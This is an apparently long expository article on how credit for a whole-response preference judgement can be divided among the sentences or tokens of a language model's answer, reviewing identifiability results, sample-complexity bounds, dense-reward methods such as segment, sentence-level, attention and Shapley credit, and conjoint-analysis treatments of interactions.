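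Developers rarely train a model all the way to the optimum, so how fast it learns also matters. When each sentence is credited with its own reward and all later rewards, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the credit of every option in state s. This doesn't change the average update, but it changes the noise in the updates. A Φ(s) close to what the rest of the answer usually earns reduces the noise, like the subtracted predictions mentioned earlier, while an arbitrary Φ can increase it. Two reward models with identical totals can therefore produce different language models after the same number of updates.

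Reusing the rewards with another language model is also risky, because the new model may write responses that the old one never produced, and no comparison has fixed their totals. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the situations a policy can reach differ greatly between the two uses. Some programs also write several drafts in parallel and drop those with low running totals. After one sentence, our answer has a running total of 1 under (1, 0, 1) and 5 under (5, −4, 1), so the program could keep or drop it based on a number that the comparisons did not determine.

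The ambiguity matters most when someone wants the sentence values themselves, for instance to explain why an answer won. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss, with the loss defined by the intended use. Suppose a developer knows that our three-sentence answer has a total value of 2 and that each sentence is worth between 0 and 1. Any one sentence could still be worth 0, if the other two are worth 1 each, or it could be worth 1. Guessing 0.5 for each sentence minimizes the largest possible error, which is still 0.5, half the range. But these guesses add up to 1.5, which doesn't match the known total. Lazzati and Metelli found more generally that the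 safest estimate of a reward can be one that the data rule out.

### How many whole judgements are enough for training?

With limited data, even the totals are uncertain. Many researchers expected this to make learning from whole responses far harder than learning from step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that under the usual assumptions about coverage it isn't. Their method takes N responses with a total score each, and finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to those scores. Let J(π) be the average true total of the responses that policy π writes, and Ĵ(π) the average total under the fitted rewards. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

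|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · ln(|R|/δ) / N )

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". H is the number of steps, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of the chance that π reaches the pair divided by the chance that the policy which produced the data reaches it.

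The theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward, but not the error in any single step's reward. If the fitted rewards add up to the right totals but are divided wrongly among the steps, the error that the theorem bounds is still zero.

C involves only single steps, which is surprising because step errors that cancel in the data might not cancel in new responses. The proof shows why this is rare when states recur. Suppose openings A and B both lead to the same middle state, which is followed by ending A or ending B. The fitted rewards are 1 too high for opening A and ending B, and 1 too low for opening B and ending A. The errors cancel when ending A follows opening A or ending B follows opening B. But the policy's choices depend only on the current state, so the data also contain mixed pairs, whose totals are off by 2, and the fitting would have corrected these errors. The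 errors that can remain are mostly those that cancel in every combination, such as rewards that are 4 too high before the middle state and 4 too low after it, so they cancel in new combinations too.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then applies to the error in the difference between the totals of two responses, one from each of two policies. It uses the worse of the two policies' coverage ratios and has an extra factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. With totals up to 3.2, as in the antibiotic example, e^(2V) is about 600. The exponential reflects a weakness of choice data. When one response is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so the choices provide little information about whether the gap is large or huge.

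For language models, though, the theorem loses most of its value because of the coverage ratio, C. If the state is the whole text so far, the coverage ratio for steps equals the ratio for whole responses, which the theorem was meant to avoid. The last state and the last token together form the complete response, so the chance of reaching that pair is the chance of writing that response. C is therefore at least as large as the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any complete response. It can't be larger, because the chance of reaching an earlier state is a sum over the responses that pass through it, and the ratio of two sums never exceeds the largest ratio among their terms.

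Suppose a new model gives every token of a particular 300-token response 1.1 times the probability that the old one gave it. The ratio for that response is 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion, and keeping the same bound requires that many times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. If all histories of the same length counted as one state, so that only the position in the response mattered, the ratio could stay at 1.1. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their discussion of Direct Preference Optimization, and say their improvement applies to settings such as robotics, where many histories can lead to the same state.

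The penalty for moving away from the original model can limit the ratio. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(total/β). If totals are between 0 and 3.2, the ratio can't exceed e^(3.2/β), however long the response is. This limit is about 25 when β is 1 and about 80 trillion when β is 0.1. So whole-response judgements can be enough for modest changes to a model, but the guarantee becomes useless for large ones.

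Collecting new data during training helps in some cases. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a learner that chooses what to try next. When good coverage is possible, the algorithm needs only about H times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards. The paper gives a similar guarantee for pairwise choices. But it also shows that the equivalence between totals and step rewards can fail with only two steps. In its two-step examples, the step rewards have d unknown parameters. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² when the learner sees step rewards, but exponentially in d when it sees only totals, even though it knows how each action changes the state. With only totals, the problem is as hard as a known one in which almost every choice earns the same and the learner has to find the few that earn more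 by chance.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a much more pessimistic result for long chains of reasoning or manufacturing. The learner sees whether each chain succeeded and tries to tell whether step t was good or bad. Different texts can have the same content, and a good early step and a bad one often lead to overlapping later content, so each further step blurs the difference. Let η be the largest share of the distinguishability that survives one step, and Δ² the distinguishability right after step t. To keep the chances of the two possible mistakes (calling a good step bad and a bad one good) from adding up to more than ε, the learner needs

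n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

outcomes, as long as η^(H−t) · Δ² is at most 1. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a step 50 places from the end takes at least 1,600 outcomes, and one 100 places from the end takes about 305,000. Emadi calculates that a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee requires a bounded ratio C, but in Emadi's setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps. The prefix calculation above supports this explanation, since the ratio for text can grow in the same way.

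The two results also concern different quantities, which makes them easier to reconcile. In the example with 100 steps to go, the chances of success after a good early step and after a bad one differ by at most 0.08 percentage points, because later steps remove nearly all of the early step's effect. Misjudging that step therefore barely changes the average outcome, which is what Jia and colleagues measure. The error still matters to someone who wants to know whether the step was correct, and it would also matter if later training changed how the model continues, so that it no longer recovered from the bad step.

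A reward model may be able to get around the decay when the same mistake occurs at different places. An arithmetic slip near the end of a response strongly affects the outcome, so a model that learned to recognise it there could penalise it near the beginning too. Emadi's bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns outcome data for one step considered alone. But the method assumes that a slip is equally bad wherever it occurs, and outcome data could hardly test that assumption for early steps.

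### Do readers judge a segment by its reward?

Comparisons between fragments would settle the ambiguity, but interpreting them requires an assumption about how people judge fragments. The usual assumption, the partial-return model, is that people add up the rewards inside each one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car scrapes the wall and escapes. The scrape has a negative reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, so adding up rewards favours the first clip, even though the car is about to crash.

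Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best continuation from state s would earn. When the next state is certain, as it is in text, a step from s to s′ with reward r has regret V*(s) − r − V*(s′). The negative of the regret is called the optimal advantage.

Take (1, 0, 1) as the true sentence rewards, and suppose that no other answer to the prompt has a higher total. The rival opens with the same sentence, but its second sentence leads the answer astray, and the best possible third sentence is then worth only 0.2:

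| | Our answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0.2 |
| Optimal advantages | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.8, 0 |

The rival's loss falls on its third sentence if we use rewards, because the value failed to appear there, and on its second if we use advantages, because the answer went wrong there. Either way, our answer leads by 0.8 and has a 69 per cent chance of winning. Knox and colleagues note that the two methods always agree when two runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no chance in the transitions. Choices between complete responses to one prompt therefore can't show whether readers judge by rewards or by advantages. Comparing only the second sentences would show this, because the partial-return model predicts an even split and the regret model predicts a 69 per cent chance for ours.

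To test which model fits people's choices better, Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare clips from a delivery game played on a grid. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better play. An essay is very different from a grid game, and readers may be worse at seeing which sentence ruled out a better answer. Still, the result means that a developer can't treat a preference between fragments as a direct measurement of reward.

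If people judge by regret and the developer fits the usual model anyway, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when this function is used as a reward. The exact advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, so it preserves the optimal policies. It also speeds up learning, because bad decisions are penalized immediately. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward.

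Errors in the fit can still lead to bad behavior. In 1,080 runs on 90 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted advantage as a reward with taking the action that had the highest fitted advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and the cause they had proposed correctly predicted which approach did better in 73 of them. If a loop back to the same state had a positive total, using the advantage as a reward made the agent repeat the loop forever. If every loop had a negative total, it made the agent hurry to finish. Text never returns to an earlier state, but the extra 0.5 per sentence in the earlier example similarly biases a model against stopping.

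Advantages can be a better training signal than the rewards people hold. Jia and colleagues proved that using the advantage under any policy as a reward leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward. If V(s) is not subtracted, the result can be a different policy, because the value of the future is counted again at every step. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the token scores implied by Direct Preference Optimization are also optimal advantages, with V* adjusted for the penalty. Such scores give every sentence of a perfect answer a zero, which is fine for training, but anyone who took those zeros as part-worths would conclude that readers valued nothing in the answer.

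## How do current methods divide one judgement among the parts?

Many ways of dividing a response's value among its parts fit the same choices, so a method that outputs one division must use something besides the choices to select it. Some methods use a list of attributes or a neural network's inductive biases. Others use a language model's probabilities or a reward model's scores for altered copies of the response.

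### Weighting a list of attributes

Compositional preference models are the closest relative of conjoint analysis. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, drew up a list of 13 attributes, including factuality, readability, repetitiveness and whether the response has enough detail, and added length as a fourteenth. A language model scores each response on one listed attribute at a time. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict people's choices:

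P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ·(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B list the attribute scores of the two responses, and λ lists the weights. This is the additive model again, with λ in place of β/s, and the same rank condition applies to the differences r_A − r_B.

The method assumes that the values of the listed qualities add up to the value of the whole response, that the list covers what readers care about, and that the scores measure what their names suggest. A conjoint researcher who puts a source into a profile knows that it is there, but here a language model has to judge how factual an answer is. If the model tends to score long answers as more factual, the weight on factuality partly reflects readers' taste for length.

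Some attributes on the list overlap, such as "readability" and "easy to understand", and "helpfulness" is close to the overall judgement that the method is supposed to break down. When two scores nearly always move together, the choices give little evidence about how to share the weight between them. The split then depends on the penalty on large weights that Go and colleagues added to pick out the most important attributes. In the earlier example of three pairs, the choices showed only that a source was worth 0.4 more than shortness. With a very small penalty on squared weights, the estimates would be 0.2 for the source and −0.2 for shortness, the smallest weights that fit. The true part-worths were 0.8 and 0.4, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that readers dislike short answers.

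Go and colleagues also rescale every score to have a standard deviation of 1, so each weight is the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in that score. If nearly all the answers in a dataset are accurate, one standard deviation of factuality is a small difference in accuracy, and factuality can get a small weight even if readers care a great deal about errors.

Go and colleagues compared the compositional model with an ordinary reward model. They used the same 3-billion-parameter language model, Flan-T5-XL, to score the attributes for the first and as the base of the second. Each model picked the best of 16 responses, and another language model compared that pick with a random one of the 16. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the compositional model's picks won 74 per cent of the time and the ordinary model's 59 per cent. On a second dataset, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. Two compositional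 models fitted to separate halves of the data also agreed more closely than two ordinary ones. That is unsurprising because a compositional model has only 14 weights to estimate, and two models can agree because they share a bias.

The largest weights went to helpfulness, detail and factual accuracy. These are weights for whole responses, so they don't yet give a dense reward.

### Averaging the rewards of segments

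Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, give rewards to short stretches of text. To find the boundaries, they use a language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The next token is usually easier to predict in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, so a new segment begins wherever the entropy exceeds a cutoff. A neural network gives each segment a reward r_t, and a response with T segments gets the average as its score:

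e = (r_1 + … + r_T) / T

They fit the network to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, using e as the utility. They chose an average after looking at examples from their data, in which the preferred answers contained more key phrases. For instance, when the question was which trees live longest, the preferred answer named bristlecone pines and the other discussed soil and climate.

Moving value between segments leaves the average unchanged, so only the network's tendency to score similar text alike selects one division.

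The average causes a further problem, because the next stage of training maximises the sum of the segment rewards. Suppose answer A has 10 segments and answer B has 30:

| | Segments | Average | Sum | Average after subtracting 1 from every segment | Sum after subtracting 1 from every segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −5 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | −0.7 | −21 |

The averages differ by 0.2 in both cases, so both sets of rewards predict that 55 per cent of readers choose A. But the sum is higher for B under the first set and for A under the second. Adding a constant k to every segment's reward doesn't change the difference between the averages, even when the answers have different lengths, but it raises the sum for an answer of T segments by k × T. The readers' choices therefore don't determine whether the language model learns to write long answers.

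Before optimisation, Yin and colleagues adjust each reward according to its place in the response:

r_t ← (r_t − m(p)) / s(p), where p = t/T

The functions m(p) and s(p) estimate the mean and standard deviation of segment rewards at relative position p. Both are straight lines in log p, fitted to a sample of existing responses. The adjustment gives a typical segment at any position a reward of about zero, regardless of k.

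In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with another model's answers. The adjustment raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, from 19.64 per cent with no adjustment to 31.05 per cent. Removing the free constant k can't explain this gain alone, because subtracting one overall mean and dividing by one overall standard deviation also removes k, and that version scored only 17.34 per cent.

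The two versions subtract nearly the same amount from a long response's total. The average of log(t/T) over its segments is close to −1 whatever T is, so the position-specific means add up to roughly a constant times T. The gap between 31.05 and 17.34 must come mainly from where in the response the rewards fall, from the different scaling at each position, or from variation between training runs. Yin and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that greetings at the start tend to earn low rewards, so subtracting one overall mean penalises them and trains an "impolite" model.

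The main experiment trained Phi3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which scored 18.89 at the start:

| Unit that the reward model learned to score | Where the rewards fell in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | End of response | 27.05 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | Each sentence | 25.56 | 2,626 |
| Token | Each token | 27.82 | 1,940 |
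| Segment | Each segment | 31.05 | 2,257 |
| Segment | End of response | 27.15 | 2,079 |
| Whole response | Each segment | 14.39 | 691 |

Segment rewards worked best, and they also beat whole-response and token rewards on two other models. When the segment model gave only its average score at the end, the result was 27.15, close to the result with an ordinary reward model. The improvement therefore seems to come from using separate rewards during training, although this comparison also replaces a sum with an average.

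Scoring the segments with an ordinary reward model reduced the win rate to 14.39, below the starting point, and cut the answers to about a third of their usual length. Such a model learns only from complete responses. Its output at the end of a segment also reflects all the text up to that point, so adding up these outputs counts the opening many times.

### Rewarding the change in a running score

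Subtracting the previous output solves the problem of counting the opening repeatedly. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define a sentence's reward as the change it makes to a running score. Let V_i be the reward model's output after sentence i, and V_0 its output for the prompt alone. Then

d_i = V_i − V_{i−1}

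and the score of a response with n sentences is a weighted sum:

R = w_1·d_1 + … + w_n·d_n

If all the weights equal w, the sum simplifies to w·(V_n − V_0). V_0 cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the result is a whole-response reward model. The intermediate scores, V_1 to V_{n−1}, then act only as potentials in potential shaping, and choices between complete responses provide no evidence about them.

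Qiu and colleagues avoid the collapse by letting the network learn unequal weights. It computes one list of numbers, q, from the whole response and another, k_i, from the text up to the end of sentence i. The weight is larger when the two match:

w_i ∝ e^(q·k_i)

They wanted a sentence to count more when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the full response. For three sentences, the score can be rearranged as

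R = w_3·V_3 − w_1·V_0 + (w_1 − w_2)·V_1 + (w_2 − w_3)·V_2

The middle scores now affect the predicted choice whenever neighbouring weights differ, but the weights are unknown too, and different weights can give the same total. If the sentence changes are (1, 0, 1), weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) both give 0.7. The language model is trained with each weight times its change as the reward, so the first sentence gets 0.5 with the first set and 0.2 with the second. The right weights have to be determined from the form of the attention mechanism and the patterns across the dataset.

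On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs with known preferences, the sentence model was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a whole-response model. This comparison tests the model's total scores, not its sentence rewards. A language model trained with the sentence rewards beat one trained with whole-response rewards in 58.5 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons. Correcting for length reduced its win rate to 51.4 per cent, so most of the advantage came from longer answers.

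Qiu and colleagues also trained a language model using the change in an ordinary reward model's score after each sentence. It lost to their own model 76.5 per cent of the time, much more often than the model trained with a single final score did. Even when rewarding these changes leaves the best policy unchanged, it can make training much noisier if the reward model was never trained to score unfinished text.

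In a variant without a special end-of-sentence marker, they compared their weighting with a plain average of the running scores V_1 to V_n. For three sentences, the plain average gives weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the successive changes in score. The model trained with the plain average won 57.6 per cent of comparisons against the whole-response model, and the one trained with their weighting won 54.9 per cent. After correcting for length, the figures were 49.8 and 52.2 per cent. The two methods therefore trained models of similar quality, although they value sentences quite differently.

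### Reading token rewards from a model's probabilities

Direct Preference Optimization needs no separate reward model, but the language model it trains implies a reward for every token. Let π(a|s) be its probability of writing token a after text s, and π_ref(a|s) the original model's probability. The implied reward is

r(s, a) = β · ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The sum over a response's tokens is the score that the method fits to people's choices.

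Take β = 1 and suppose, for simplicity, that only two continuations are possible: a citation and a joke. The original model writes each half the time, and the trained model writes the citation 80 per cent of the time. The citation's implied reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the joke's is ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Adding 0.92 to both would give 1.39 and 0, which a developer could offset elsewhere in the response by potential shaping. The trained model can't express that pair, because it can't make both continuations more likely than before. Since probabilities add up to 1, its rewards must satisfy

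Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · e^(r(s,a)/β) = 1

after every possible text s. Only one member of each family of shaped rewards meets this condition. It is the optimal advantage that Rafailov and colleagues identified, adjusted for the penalty.

This determines a single division, but it does so through the arithmetic of probabilities and adds no information about readers. The rewards also depend on the original model. With β = 1, a token that already had a probability of 90 per cent can get a reward of at most ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, no matter how much readers value it. If omitting it would ruin the answer, the alternatives get large negative rewards. A token that started at 1 per cent can get a reward of up to about 4.6. These numbers can guide training, but someone who read them as part-worths would underrate anything good that the original model already did reliably.

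### Dividing a finished score

Other methods keep an ordinary reward model and divide its score R after the response is complete. In 2024, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with the reward model's attention weights, which control how much information its last layer takes from each token when computing the score. They rescaled the weights a_t to add up to 1 and gave each token the reward

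r_t = a_t · R

Dividing a response's score among its tokens in proportion to the network's attention weights requires almost no extra computation. It assumes that the tokens with the largest weights contributed most to the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, because attention weights can't be negative, all the tokens in a response get rewards with the same sign, even when some parts are good and others bad.

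That sign can also be arbitrary. Suppose R = 1 and a citation has half the attention, so its reward is 0.5. Subtracting 2 from the score of every answer to the prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, but changes R to −1 and the citation's reward to −0.5.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score with Shapley values, which game theorists use to share a group's winnings among its members. The reward model scores copies of the response in which some parts are blank. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in S remain, and N the number of parts. The credit for part i is

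φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the score from adding part i, over all the orders in which one could add the parts. Suppose the direct answer alone scores 1.2, the citation alone 0.4 and both together 2.0, with an empty response at zero. Adding the direct answer raises the score by 1.2 if it comes first and by 1.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 1.4. The citation's is 0.6. A part that lowers the score can get negative credit, and the credits always add up to R.

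The unknown constant also affects these credits, because Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty response to zero instead of scoring it with the reward model. Adding c to all the other scores adds c/N to each part's credit. If c is −2, the direct answer's credit falls to 0.4 and the citation's to −0.4, so the citation now appears harmful. The constant would cancel if the same reward model scored the empty response too.

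The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of parts, which means more than a million scores for 20 parts. Cao and colleagues reduce the number by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences and using an approximation that considers fewer combinations. They still have to assume that the reward model gives meaningful scores to texts with parts missing, which they list as a limitation. The model learned from people's comparisons of complete responses, so its scores for incomplete ones may not match readers' judgements.

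Attention shares and Shapley values both preserve each response's total reward, so the best policy stays the same. But common training algorithms credit a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. This is safe if later text can't change earlier rewards, but with these methods it can, because they compute the shares from the finished response.

For example, suppose the second sentence of an answer can be a citation, which gives the whole answer a score of 2, or a joke, which gives it a score of 1. With the citation, the attention shares are 0.9 for the first sentence and 0.1 for the second. With the joke, they are 0.2 and 0.8. The citation then receives 0.2 and the joke 0.8, so training favours the joke. Both papers let a developer reduce this risk by dividing only part of the score and leaving the rest at the end. If half is left at the end, the citation receives 1.1 and the joke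 0.9.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the score among sentences first and then among the tokens in each sentence. They delete single words from a sentence, up to three in turn, and record the changes in the reward model's score and in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these changes, a regression estimates a vector v_i, which describes how the score responds to changes in the meaning of sentence i. A bargaining rule then looks for positive numbers b_i that satisfy

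u_i = Σ_j (v_i · v_j) · b_j and b_i · u_i = 1

and gives each sentence the reward R · u_i / Σ_j u_j.

If the vectors are at right angles, the first equation becomes u_i = |v_i|²·b_i, and the solution is u_i = |v_i|. Each sentence's share then depends only on how strongly it affects the score. With vectors of length 2, 1 and 1 and a total of 2, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Reversing the second vector, so that deletions that lowered the score now raise it, doesn't change these rewards. In this case, a sentence that makes the answer worse gets the same positive reward as one that makes it better by the same amount.

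In the second stage, a small network gives the tokens in each sentence positive weights that add up to 1. The network learns these weights without token labels while the language model trains. Chen and colleagues use the weights to adjust the size of each token's update within limits, while the response's overall result determines the update's direction. They say they designed the method for stable training rather than maximum precision in assigning credit.

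### Does better training show that the values are right?

A method can improve training even if its part values are wrong, because spreading a score along a response may help by itself. Comparing each method with an even split, which treats all tokens alike, is a way to check this. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both did so on three tasks. The table shows average reward-model scores, which are comparable only within a row:

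| Study | Task | One score at the end | Even split | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Chan and colleagues | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Chan and colleagues | Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues | Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues | Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

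In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, the even split accounted for 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement, so attention weights added little. They helped more with film reviews, where the even split did worse than a single score. Shapley credit beat the even split on all three tasks, most clearly on summaries, which suggests that its shares contained useful information about the reward model's scores. Language model judges also preferred responses trained with Shapley credit to those from ordinary training, in 61.2 per cent of comparisons for summaries and 56.3 per cent for dialogue.

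The 2026 method's advantage over an even split was smaller. When Chen and colleagues replaced the bargaining rule with equal shares for all sentences and kept the token stage, the method won 51.4 per cent of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 38.8 per cent, with the rest tied. The full method won 53.3 per cent and lost 38.3 per cent. Bargaining did make the training objective fluctuate less. Training the token network in advance might have made its weights more accurate, but it didn't improve stability. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the limits on the weights.

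They also argue that very fine division can amplify noise in the reward model's scores. In one run with a high learning rate, the average reward under attention shares and Shapley credit fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while their own method remained stable. This is a reason to prefer coarse or bounded rewards when the scores are noisy, even if the finer values are correct on average.

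An experiment by Yin and colleagues separates training from valuation most clearly. They kept the segment rewards fixed and changed only how they placed each one within its segment. Dividing a segment's reward equally among its tokens gave a length-controlled win rate of 31.05 per cent on AlpacaEval, against 25.98 when they didn't divide it. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the undivided rewards did better, with 39.1 per cent against 34.0. Both placements give every segment and every response the same total, so people's choices can't be evidence for one over the other. These differences of about five points therefore don't show which tokens readers value.

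Correct values might train a model more slowly than incorrect ones, as the true reward did in the grid worlds. A developer who only wants a better language model can reasonably choose whichever rewards work best in training, but someone who wants to know why readers preferred an answer can't choose them that way.

The papers support their segment values more directly with a few examples. In an answer about earthquakes that repeated a sentence several times, Yin and colleagues' model gave the repetitions low rewards, while a token-level model gave some of their tokens high rewards. Qiu and colleagues show an answer to a struggling student in which practical advice scores well and a complaint about dull routines scores badly. In Cao and colleagues' film review, "moving" gets 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while most of a phrase about disturbing scenes gets negative credit. These values look sensible,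 but the researchers chose the examples, and obvious repetitions and strongly emotional words are easy cases. A stronger test would compare the values of many ordinary sentences with step labels not used in the fitting.

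## What if the value of one part depends on the others?

A careful reader may value a source for a correct claim but give a wrong answer no credit for citing one. Leaving length aside, the utilities of the antibiotic answers would then be:

| | Unsourced | Sourced | Gain from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| **Wrong** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The interaction between correctness and sourcing is the difference between the two gains, 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. A model can represent it with a term for the combination:

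U = 2.0 × correct + 0.8 × correct × sourced

A main-effects model has no such term, so it has to give a source the same part-worth in every answer. Suppose a researcher asks readers to choose between two copies of an answer, one with a source and one without. They pick the sourced copy 69 per cent of the time if the answer is correct and half the time if it is wrong. The fitted part-worth then depends on how many of the answers were correct:

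| Share of answers that are correct | Sourced copy wins | Reported part-worth of a source |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 52% | 0.08 |

The readers have the same preferences in every row. Two research teams could get estimates of a source's value that differ ninefold only because they took their answers from language models of different quality. None of the three numbers is right for any single answer. A reward model that used the part-worth from the top row would give a wrong answer an extra 0.71 for a citation that readers consider worthless. This error affects few answers in data where nine in ten are correct, but a language model that learned to attach citations to its guesses would get the extra reward every time.

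### Interactions that don't depend on a baseline

The usual definition of an interaction effect compares a combination of levels (a, b) with a baseline (a₀, b₀):

I(a, b) = u(a, b) − u(a₀, b) − u(a, b₀) + u(a₀, b₀)

If the baseline is a wrong, unsourced answer, the correct, sourced answer has an interaction effect of 0.8 and every other combination has zero. Making the correct, sourced answer the baseline moves the 0.8 to the wrong, unsourced one. This dependence on the baseline is easy to notice in a table with four cells, but it causes more trouble with attributes such as religion or occupation, which have many levels and no natural baseline.

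Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, replace the fixed baseline with averages. Let ψ(a) be the average effect of changing a₀ to a, taken over the distribution of the other attribute, and define ψ(b) the same way. Their average marginal interaction effect is what remains of a combination's effect after subtracting both:

π(a, b) = u(a, b) − u(a₀, b₀) − ψ(a) − ψ(b)

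If half the answers are correct and half have a source, correctness adds 2.4 on average and a source adds 0.4. Relative to a wrong, unsourced answer, π is 2.8 − 2.4 − 0.4 = 0 for the correct, sourced answer and −0.4 for both the correct, unsourced answer and the wrong, sourced one. A different baseline would shift every value of π by the same amount, so the gap of 0.4 would remain.

The result still depends on which answers are in the data. If 90 per cent are correct, a source adds 0.72 on average, and π for a wrong answer with a source becomes −0.72. Egami and Imai therefore recommend taking the distribution of attributes from the population the researcher wants to describe. They also warn that averaged effects may be of little use for finding the best combination, and that the effects of particular combinations should be estimated directly for that purpose.

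They applied the method to an experiment by Elizabeth Carlson, who asked 547 people in Ugandan villages to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates. The candidates differed in ethnicity, record in office, platform and degree. Sharing the voter's ethnicity raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 5.3 percentage points on average. This figure is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes. But the effect was 10.7 points for members of parliament with a good record and almost zero for those without one. Shared ethnicity worked much like the source in the antibiotic answers.

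Adding up the averages can predict the wrong winner. For example, a voter might choose between a businessman of their own ethnicity and a member of parliament of another ethnicity, neither with a good record. Shared ethnicity adds 5.3 points and being a businessman subtracts 4.7, so the sum puts the businessman 0.6 points ahead. But Egami and Imai estimate that the combination subtracts a further 3.0, which puts him 2.4 points behind.

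### Why additive models often predict well anyway

Main effects estimated from balanced data would be 2.4 for correctness and 0.4 for a source. Whenever readers prefer one of the four antibiotic answers to another, these values correctly predict which one they prefer. The predicted margins are wrong, but a test that only counts correctly predicted winners wouldn't detect the error.

Conjoint researchers found this kind of robustness repeatedly. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) summarise earlier work showing that linear models are robust to large errors in their weights if more of each attribute is always better, and especially if the attributes are positively correlated. When good qualities occur together, one option tends to be better on nearly everything, so almost any positive weights will rank it first. In one set of simulations, part-worths derived from only the order of the levels and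 the order of the attributes' importance had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true ones.

Adding interactions can make predictions worse. Green and Srinivasan, in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990), report that models with interaction terms often predicted new judgements less well than models without them, because each extra term is another quantity to estimate from the same data. They give a formula for the expected squared error of a model's predictions, as a share of the variance in people's ratings:

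E = (R_g² − R_m²) + (1 − R_g²) · (1 + k/n)

R_m² is the share of variance the model explains, adjusted for its number of parameters, and R_g² is the same figure for the most general model under consideration. k is the number of parameters in the model, and n is the number of profiles the person rated. The first term is the error from leaving something out of the model, and the second includes the error from estimating too many parameters.

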